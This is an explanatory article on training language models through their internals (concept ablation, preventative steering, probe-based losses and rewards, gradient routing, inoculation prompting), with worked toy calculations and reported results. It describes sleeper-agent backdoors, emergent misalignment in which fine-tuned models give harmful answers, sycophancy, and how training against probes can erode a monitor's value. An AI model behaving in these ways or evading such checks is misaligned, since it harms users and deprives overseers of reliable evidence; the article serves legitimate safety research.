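# Using a model's internals to train it: guarantees by construction and the loss of an independent check

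## What does it mean to train a model on its own internals?

Training a neural network normally means judging its outputs. A developer shows a language model some text, compares its prediction with the right answer (or scores the response it wrote), and adjusts the model to improve its next attempt. The developer doesn't specify what should happen between input and output. Newer methods also act on this internal computation. Some add or delete a pattern in it while the model learns. Others control which part of the network learns from which data, or score the internal computation and train the model to improve the score. Researchers have tried to use these methods to reduce toxic text, dishonesty, invented facts and hazardous knowledge.

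Most of these methods use tools from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally and how that produces their behaviour. Researchers more commonly use these tools to examine a model after training. Using them during training raises a separate difficulty, and explaining it requires some terminology.

### Activations, gradients and rewards

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The *activations* are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. Training changes the weights, and after training they stay the same for every input.

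In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the stream, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added to it. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP transforms what has gathered at each token. In "she sat on the river bank", attention can copy information about "river" to the position of "bank", and later layers can then read from the stream which kind of bank this is.

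Training also needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly. For next-word prediction the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct word: about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. In the forward pass, the network computes its activations and output. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient. Each weight is then changed slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* is more training of this kind on a model that already works, for instance on a few thousand medical questions with good answers.

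*Reinforcement learning* replaces the right answer with a reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and by trial and error it settles on heating when the room is cold. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and the whole response takes the place of the switch. The simplest algorithms change the weights $\theta$ along

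$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reward $r$ enters as a plain multiplier. A well-rewarded response becomes more likely, but the update carries no information about how the reward came about or which internal change would have raised it.

### Reading a concept from activations

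Interpretability researchers have found that models seem to represent many concepts and traits as directions in the space of activations, called *concept directions*. If so, the size of the activations along a direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it should make the concept stronger or weaker in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard this account as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

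Real activations have thousands of components, but two will do for an example. Let the activations be $h = (3, 4)$ and the concept direction $w = (1, 1)$. The dot product $h \cdot w = 7$ measures the concept. To delete it, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w = (3,4) - 3.5\,(1,1) = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The dot product with $w$ is now zero. Adding $w$ to the original $h$ instead gives $(4,5)$ and raises the dot product to 9. So anyone who has found the direction can use it both to detect the feature it represents and to strengthen or weaken that feature.

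A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from activations. A linear probe computes $z = w \cdot h + b$ and flags the input when $z$ is positive. With $b = -5$, the example scores 2, so the probe flags it. Fitting a probe can take very little work. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activations on prompts where the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average on prompts where it answers no. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in those prompts. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that it would rank the triggered input higher in more than 99% of random pairs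 of one triggered and one ordinary input.

A successful probe shows that information about a property can be read from a model's internals, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property. In an example from the same survey, a direction that steers refusals may not be the only way the model represents refusal. So if a probe detects nothing, the property may still be present.

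### Construction and inspection

A developer can trust that a model has some property either because they trained it in a way that should produce that property (construction) or because somebody examined the finished model and found it there (inspection).

Filtering the training data is a simple case of construction. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text associated with biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models should be ignorant of that material because they never read it, to the extent that the filter removed it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a case that involves internals. Its recipe adds concept labels to the training data, adds interpretability terms to the usual loss, and sends the model's predictions through a set of named concepts. Each concept's contribution to an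 output can then be calculated directly from the forward pass.

That last property is a *guarantee by construction*, meaning that it follows from how the developer built and trained the model, without any test of the result. The architecture ensures only that one can compute the contribution of a unit labelled "medicine". Whether the unit tracks medicine depends on how well the training worked, and one has to inspect the unit to find out.

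Inspection has gaps too. Behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs, so they can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Looking at internals can catch what outputs conceal, as with the sleeper agents, but explanations of internals are often incomplete. Another complaint is that evaluation comes only after training. *Intentional design*, a statement by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes ordinary practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again. Goodfire wants to use its tools to shape training while it is under way, and it has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells those tools.

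An inspection is most useful when training did not depend on it, for the same reason that developers keep test questions out of the training data. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team searched popular open datasets for sequences of eight words or word pieces that also appear in benchmark questions. Among other overlaps, they found questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH in the NuminaMath training set. A model trained on that set may score well on MATH because it is good at mathematics or because it saw the questions in training, and we can't tell which from the score.

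The same thing can happen to a probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonesty probe fails to flag 95% of honest models and 5% of dishonest ones. An honest model is then 19 times as likely as a dishonest one to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is evidence of honesty. If a developer instead trains every model until the probe no longer flags it, honest and dishonest models all go unflagged, and the result is no longer evidence of honesty. The training may well have made more of the models honest, but showing that requires other evidence. This is the extreme case, and a tool that played a smaller part in training may keep some of its value as evidence. A *held-out check* is an inspection tool that the developer keeps out of training altogether.

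A held-out probe can be independent and still be out of date. Any further training can cause *representation drift*, a change in how the model encodes a concept. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that this drift can lower an old probe's score while the unwanted behaviour continues. A held-out probe may therefore need refitting before its score is informative.

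### Where training touches the internals

People define this subject more or less broadly. Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, uses the term "interpretability-in-the-loop" for training where the output of an interpretability tool is used in the loss or the reward. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also includes edits to the internals during training. A still wider definition includes methods that control where in the network learning happens. All these methods can be grouped by the stage of the training step at which they act.

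Some methods edit the forward pass, changing the model's activations during fine-tuning. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) projects chosen concept directions out of the activations, using the subtraction shown above. The projection also affects the backward pass, so at that point in the network, earlier layers receive no gradient for anything they write along a deleted direction. *Preventative steering* adds the direction of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it when the model goes into use. Lambert's reasoning is that the model doesn't have to shift towards the trait to fit the data, because the steering already supplies it.

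*Gradient routing* leaves the forward pass alone and masks the gradient, so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, implement it in one line per layer. Where a layer produces activations $a$ and the mask is $m$, they pass on

$$m \cdot a + (1-m)\cdot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ lets the value through but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the output does not change. Going backwards, only the share $m$ gets through, which is everything when $m$ is 1 and nothing when $m$ is 0.

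A *representation-based loss* is a training loss that the developer computes from activations and differentiates through them. The probe is a common ingredient. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses, for each token the model writes, a penalty of

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z), \qquad z = w \cdot h + b$$

summed over probes when there are several, and adds a second term that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to those of the original. In the two-number example $z$ is 2 and the penalty is 3. The gradient with respect to the activations is simply $w$, so the quickest way down runs straight against the concept direction: moving from $(3,4)$ to $(2,3)$ cuts the penalty to 1, and at $(1.5, 2.5)$ it is zero. Backpropagation passes that instruction on to the weights. Whether the behaviour improves along with the activations is a matter for experiment.

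With a *probe reward*, the probe's score goes into the reward of a reinforcement learning run, and no gradient passes through the probe. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses this method to train a model towards factually correct claims. The probe doesn't have to read the activations of the model being trained. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of the company's staff. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model and ends in a layer that turns activations into a score. A commenter under Nanda's essay points out that such a reward model is more or less a probe. A probe can also pick the better of two responses for preference training, as in Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based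 Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). The model is then trained on the probe's choice, again with no gradient passing through the probe.

| Where it acts | Method | What it reads | What it changes | Do gradients flow through the interpretability tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Concept ablation fine-tuning | Concept directions found beforehand | Activations during fine-tuning, with those directions removed | Yes, through the projection, but there is no score to lower |
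| Forward pass | Preventative steering | An unwanted trait's direction, found beforehand | Activations during fine-tuning, with that direction added | They pass the added direction unchanged; there is no score to lower |
| Path of the gradient | Gradient routing | Labels on the training data | Which parts of the network each example updates | There is no such tool |
| Loss | Representation-based loss | Current activations, often through a probe | The quantity that training minimises | Yes |
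| Reward | Probe reward | Activations of the model or of a frozen copy, through a probe | How strongly training reinforces each response | No |

Whether the probe is used in the loss or the reward, the developer can freeze it at the start, keep updating it as the model changes, or discard it and fit a new one after each step. An updated probe keeps up with drift in the model's representations, and it is also more deeply involved in training than a frozen one.

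Gradient routing stands apart in what it asks for. It needs labels saying which data should go where, and no interpretation of an existing model. Ablation, steering and probes all exploit structure that somebody has already found, whereas routing creates structure in a place the developer picked in advance. Cloud and colleagues show this with a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that keeps the code sparse. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Such a split does not come about for free: a code learned from only one group of digits turned out to be good enough to reconstruct the other group too. (The interpretable language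 models described earlier create structure as well, through their architecture and loss, so the contrast does not line up perfectly with the table.)

Each of these ways of training a model raises the questions of which properties the developer can rely on because of how the training worked, and how much an interpretability tool can still establish about the finished model. Researchers disagree about the second question, some so strongly that they think developers should avoid such training. The answer may differ from one row of the table to another.

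## How does editing activations during fine-tuning change what a model learns?

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model much more than its training data seem to contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. It is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer can cause it by accident. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) lists some surprisingly mild data that have produced it, including sequences of "evil" numbers and unpopular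 aesthetic preferences.

The effect of fine-tuning can be large and hard to undo. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model's activations towards honesty as it wrote lowered the rate only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

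Narrow data can have broad effects because more than one solution fits the data. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, can fit it by learning to give bad advice about medicine or by becoming malicious in general. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. Gradient descent therefore tends to reach the general solution. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) and preventative steering are both meant to change which solution training reaches without changing the data.

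### Deleting a direction

Casademunt and colleagues introduced CAFT in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, reimplemented it for a comparison of several methods, and they describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the troublesome data. Run the original and the copy on the same text, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
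2. Look for the main directions in these differences. Principal component analysis does this by finding the directions along which the differences vary most. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many more specific features, are an alternative.
3. Have a person or another language model read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and decide whether the direction represents something unwanted.
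4. Fine-tune the original model on the data, projecting the unwanted directions out of its activations throughout.
5. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the projection is

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

$V^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations extend along each direction, and multiplying by $V$ turns those measurements back into a vector to subtract. With a single direction, this is the same subtraction as in the earlier example with $(3,4)$ and $(1,1)$.

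Riché and colleagues changed the first step by taking the differences from a model they had trained to show only the unwanted trait, so that the wanted behaviour would not appear among the directions. They kept five directions at each of three layers. They then gave a judge model the 20 passages that activated each direction most strongly at either end, and it scored the direction's relevance to the unwanted concept from 0 to 100. They deleted any direction that scored at least 70.

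A toy model shows what the deletion does to learning. Imagine a model that scores job applicants using two features: $x_1$ is 1 for relevant experience and $x_2$ is 1 for a degree from a famous university. Every applicant in the training data has both or neither, and the correct score is 1 for those with both and 0 for the rest. The model predicts

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and training minimises the squared error, with both weights starting at zero. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, the two weights receive identical gradients. They grow together and stop at 0.5 each. If the developer deletes $x_2$ during training, $w_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 0, while $w_1$ has to do all the work and rises to 1. The two models fit the training data equally well. They differ on applicants unlike any in the data, with the deletion now switched off:

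| Applicant | Score after plain training | Score after training with $x_2$ deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Experience and famous degree | 1 | 1 |
| Experience only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Famous degree only | 0.5 | 0 |

The toy model started $w_2$ at zero, but a pretrained model already uses many concepts, so suppose $w_2$ starts at 0.3 instead. Deleting $x_2$ still blocks its gradient, so $w_2$ stays at 0.3 while $w_1$ rises to 1. Once the deletion ends, an applicant with both features scores 1.3. In the toy model, ablation stops fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on a concept but doesn't reduce the reliance it already had. The projection itself guarantees only that nothing passes along the deleted directions at the chosen layers during training.

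### Adding a direction

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. The method starts from a *persona vector*, a concept direction for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up.

To extract an "evil" vector, one asks the model the same questions under two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt tells the model to be evil and the other tells it to be helpful. A judge model checks the answers, and only questions where both prompts worked as intended stay in the set. The vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations:

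$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell^{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell^{-}(q_i)$$

Here $h_\ell^{+}(q_i)$ is the average of $h_\ell$ over the tokens of the evil answer to question $q_i$, and $h_\ell^{-}(q_i)$ is the same average for the helpful answer. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and stops adding the vector afterwards.

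It seems odd that making a model more evil during training should leave it less evil afterwards. A second toy calculation helps. Let $\theta$ be the shift towards the trait that the weights learn, and suppose that fitting the data requires a total shift of 1. The steering supplies $\alpha$ of it, so the loss is

$$(\theta + \alpha - 1)^2$$

and training reaches its minimum at $\theta = 1 - \alpha$. Without steering, the weights learn the full shift of 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the loss is zero from the start and the weights learn nothing. With $\alpha = 0.6$ they learn the remaining 0.4. With $\alpha = 1.5$ the steering overshoots, and the weights compensate by learning a shift of $-0.5$. That learned shift stays when the steering ends, so the model finishes with less of the trait than it had at the beginning.

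In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a real model. (Some of them work at Goodfire, which helped fund the research.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on manipulative and cruel answers, and measured whether the gradient pushed the activations towards the evil vector or away from it. Without steering, it pushed towards the vector. As they increased the steering strength, the loss fell to a minimum at 0.75, and the push reversed between 0.5 and 0.75. Their usual strength of 2 overshot both points. After training, the steered model's own activations were further from the evil end of the direction than the original model's, while those of a model trained without steering had moved towards it.

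But the match is only partial. If the whole trait lay along that one vector, steering at a strength of about 0.75 should have left no evil for the weights to learn. At strength 1, a judge model still scored the trained model 63.3 out of 100 for evil, and the score fell to 2.8 only at strength 9. Some of the trait must enter the model in another way, perhaps through other directions or layers.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They left the activations alone and edited only the gradient along the evil direction, at every layer, for one pass through the data. Forcing this gradient to point away from evil cut the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to point towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even when the training data were normal. The same edits along a random direction had no effect. The sign of the gradient along the evil direction therefore mattered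 a great deal, but removing that gradient only lowered the score from 90.0 to 89.6. The model could evidently acquire the trait without any gradient along the vector that represents it.

### Why opposite edits can have the same effect

Ablation and steering both remove the training pressure to learn a concept. Ablation erases whatever the model writes along the concept's direction, so learning the concept can't lower the loss. With steering, the activations already contain the concept, so the model doesn't need to learn it. In both cases, the model has to fit more of the data using other patterns that could explain it.

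Deleting a direction can work when blocking its gradient does not, perhaps because deletion also changes the forward pass. When Grant and colleagues removed only the gradient, the evil direction stayed in the activations, so later layers could still learn to use it. CAFT deletes the direction from the activations as well, which makes it unavailable to later layers.

The two edits also have different effects on a trait the model already has. Ablation leaves existing weights alone, as with the 0.3 in the job example, but steering that overshoots can reduce them. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be strongly evil, then continued training it on the same kind of data. Its evil score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without. Steering only has this effect when it is strong enough, so the developer also has to tune its strength.

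Ablation removes information, so a task that legitimately uses the concept has to be done without it. Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every input, which preserves the differences between inputs. With steering, a model could in principle still learn to be nastier about medicine than about cookery, because a constant vector can't match a trait that varies across the data.

### How well the edits work

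Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of preventative steering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contains insecure code, and the other three contain subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security. They then asked the models general questions, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. A coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first for the 7-billion-parameter model and then for the 32-billion-parameter model.

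| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting | Selected ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 4.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 40.8 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.5 / 4.5 | 0.8 / 4.0 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 35.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 9.8 / 5.8 | 1.5 / 7.9 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 40.8 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 17.9 / 6.3 | 1.3 / 5.7 |

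Steering cut misalignment in the smaller model by 96.6% on average, and the steered model's answers were more coherent than the undefended model's. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is consistent across datasets and model sizes.

The last column shows Kaczér and colleagues' own method, which needs no access to the model's internals during training. They mix in 5% ordinary question-and-answer data, choosing examples that an aligned model predicts well and deliberately misaligned models predict badly. They also filter out refusals, which had been making the models less coherent. For the smaller model, selecting data this way works nearly as well as steering.

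Steering also often stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. The larger model gave bad medical advice in 64.3% of its answers to medical questions after undefended training, but in only 3.2% after training with steering. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they want a defence that prevents the broad misalignment and still lets a customer's data have their narrow effect. The selected ordinary data left most of the narrow behaviour in place, with bad advice in 59.2% of answers.

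Steering did not impair learning on harmless supervised tasks. One task was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, which a model can learn only by departing from what it previously learned. Steered models learned it about as well as undefended ones, but models trained with a defence that penalises any departure from the original model's predictions could not learn it. On questions in Faroese, steered training even did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

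The results were different in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, and without the vector its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added during training, it finished at 66.0% at strength 1 and 38.3% at strength 5. The toy calculation assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which it writes with the vector switched on. Rewards collapsed during the steered training, which left few good answers to reinforce.

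Steering is even harder to use when the training data mix traits the model should learn with traits it shouldn't. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, treating the capitals as a harmless habit worth learning. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced its evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but also cut the capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. The usual check for side effects would miss this, because it measures knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

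Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found another drawback that the usual check misses. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, and varied the steering strength from 0 to 3. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and coherence also held up. Even at full strength, hallucination still scored between 70.0% and 94.6%, and sycophancy between 27.9% and 76.4%.

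Steering also had an unintended effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests. When the smaller Qwen model was trained on the hallucination data, steering reduced the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse, and that steering mostly counteracted this. With the sycophancy data, the changes were smaller and the benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose slightly with steering, from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test fell. These were single runs, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones are hard to dismiss, and they suggest that steering with a persona vector can affect more than the trait the vector is named after.

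Independent evidence on CAFT is thinner. Riché and colleagues compared it with other methods in nine set-ups, each with training data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data was reckless advice on extreme sports translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises among the existing methods, ahead of CAFT, but the results varied a lot between set-ups. The study also tested a single reimplementation of CAFT that took its directions from a different source, so the original might perform differently.

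Riché and colleagues' own method performed best, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the size of its advantage is unclear. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter trains on the mixed data, and discard the first afterwards. The method uses the same principle as preventative steering, but with a learned change to the weights instead of a single vector. An adapter with random weights did not protect the model, so the protection seems to come from supplying the trait.

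### Inoculation with words

*Inoculation prompting* supplies the trait through text alone. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then removes it when deploying the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works much as steering is thought to, because the instruction narrows the gap between the model's existing behavior and the training data, which reduces the pressure to adopt the trait in general.

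Loss measurements fit this explanation better for prompts than for steering vectors. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, evil prompts lowered the average loss on the evil data from 3.70 to 3.36 before any training. Steering at strength 2 raised it to 3.97 but still protected the model. Prompts make the data less surprising, while strong steering makes the model more evil than the data, so training corrects for the excess. Consistent with this, prompts did much less than steering to reduce a trait the model already had.

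In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, prompting was clearly a weaker defence than steering, especially on the smaller model. Grant and colleagues found the opposite on Llama-3.1-8B, where prompts lowered the evil score to 0.9 and steering lowered it only to 55.8, at settings chosen to have roughly similar side effects. The choice of prompts also mattered when they trained on sycophantic data. A single fixed prompt left a sycophancy score of 5.6 on average, compared with 41.1 when they drew from three different prompts. Prompting also worked with reinforcement learning, reaching 91.0% on the mathematics task where steering had failed. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

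An inoculation prompt works reliably only if the model responds to it. Models with safety training refuse to produce hate speech, so a prompt asking for it does little to explain hateful training data. Riché and colleagues tried three traits that prompts could not reliably bring out, and prompting was among the weakest methods. Steering succeeded on two of the three. Persona vectors still have some of the same problem because extracting them also relies on prompts. For these traits, Riché and colleagues had to loosen the rules for choosing examples to get any vectors.

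A more troubling weakness is that the model may learn to show the trait only in certain contexts. It then behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when part of a prompt resembles the training instruction. In Riché and colleagues' tests, even prompts that negated the instruction could bring the unwanted behaviour back. Steering doesn't leave quite this kind of trigger, because users can't type an activation vector, but the behaviour that remains after steering can still depend on context. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, changing the system prompt between training and testing removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after either defence.

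Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce the problem by leaving a few examples uninoculated. They find examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, about 5% of the data, and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour. They repeat these examples until they make up a quarter of the training, and inoculate the rest as usual. Across six combinations of model and traits, this reduced the leakage and preserved more of the wanted behaviour, though the models still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly asked them to. Mistakenly putting a bad example under an ordinary prompt did far more harm than putting a clean one under the inoculation prompt.

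### The path of least resistance

An obvious objection to all these methods is that gradient descent, which is very good at finding ways to lower a loss, might find a way around the edit. Nanda, who helped develop CAFT, replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the edit, the edit has to be very robust. If another good solution exists, the edit only has to be hard enough to defeat that gradient descent prefers the other solution. He says that this "seems to somewhat work" in CAFT.

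In the job example, suppose the deletion is leaky, so the famous degree still registers at a tenth of its normal strength during training. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each feature a weight proportional to its strength, so experience gets a weight of about 0.99 and the degree about 0.10. With the deletion switched off, an applicant with only experience scores 0.99 and one with only the degree scores 0.10. The leak hardly matters because experience was an easy alternative to learn from.

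Suppose experience also registers at a tenth of full strength. The two features are equally strong again, and both weights have to grow to 5 to produce the right scores. When the degree feature returns to full strength after training, the applicant with only a degree scores 5, compared with 0.99 under plain training. The same leaky edit therefore makes the problem worse when the alternative feature is weak.

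Emergent misalignment looks like a favourable case on this argument. The narrow solution takes a larger change to the weights than the broad one, but gradient descent can reach it, and an edit may be enough to make training arrive there instead. Experiments are needed to find out how often other problems are like this.

An edit can also miss the relevant direction. Add a third feature to the job example, say an address in the university town, that always agrees with the degree. Deleting only the degree feature splits the weight between experience and the address, so an applicant with the degree and the address but no experience still scores 0.5. Something similar may explain why hallucination is so hard to prevent. On Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues found that the hallucination data were not pushing the model along the hallucination vector, so adding the vector at strength 3 only reduced the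 trait score from 99.2 to 98.5. The same strength reduced the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5, and there the gradient had reversed as intended. Grant and colleagues suggest measuring this gradient before training, as a test that takes little compute, to see whether a vector will work. The test isn't foolproof, since on Qwen2.5-7B the hallucination vector strongly reversed the gradient but only reduced the score from 99.3 to 86.0. A direction that was right at the start may also become wrong as training changes the model.

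Sometimes the model has no alternative solution to find. If only the famous degree predicted success, deleting it would leave the model with nothing better than guessing the average. Bad medical advice may be partly like this, since it is hard to see how a model would learn to give dangerous advice without drawing on anything related to harm. Steering reduced insecure code much less in Kaczér and colleagues' larger model, which wrote it in 46.3% of answers, against 56.7% without a defence. This is perhaps because a model can copy a flawed coding pattern without drawing on anything related to malice. The same difficulty would affect legitimate tasks. A developer who deleted the concept of deception while training a model to recognise scams would be removing what the model needed to learn.

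## Can a capability be confined to a part of the network and then deleted?

Concept ablation withholds a concept while the model is learning. A developer could instead let the model learn everything and remove a capability afterwards. Unlearning methods try to do this to a finished model, but they tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, and a little more training on the subject brings it back. Filtering the training data is more robust, but it needs labels for a huge number of documents, and developers get those labels from inexpensive classifiers that make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of those it flags are relevant. Using it means discarding over 8% of the training data.

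Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls which part of the network learns it, so that the developer can delete that part later. "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens," a member of Cloud's team said in a 2024 talk.

### Blocking part of the backward pass

In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient at any point in the network is a sum over everything that point feeds into. Cloud and colleagues put an adjustable weight on each term of the sum:

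$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a value somewhere in the network, and the sum runs over the values $u$ that $v$ feeds directly. The tilde marks a gradient that routing may have altered. The developer sets the weights $\alpha$ separately for each training example, usually to 0 or 1. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation.

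Suppose $v$ feeds two neurons, which contribute 6 and −4 to its gradient, so the ordinary gradient at $v$ is 2. If the developer blocks the gradient at the second neuron, the weights leading into that neuron get no gradient from this example. The gradient at $v$ also rises from 2 to 6, so the block affects what earlier layers learn. The stop-gradient line given in the first section is the only code needed.

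In the handwritten-digit network from the first section, the separate decoder served to check that routing had worked. Cloud and colleagues call it a "certificate". It was a held-out check because its training never changed the code, so when it failed on the digits 0 to 4, the information about them was very probably missing from the half of the code it used.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that entry. The next closest were variants of the word, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California. A developer can therefore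 choose in advance where a concept will go, but related concepts may end up there too. This helps when the labels are incomplete, but it is a drawback if the developer wants to delete what the model knows about California and keep what it knows about Texas.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove stories about forests, defined as any story containing words such as "tree" or "woodland", which made up 20% of the data. The procedure has three steps:

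1. Add new neurons, with random starting weights, to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On chosen tokens in the forest stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

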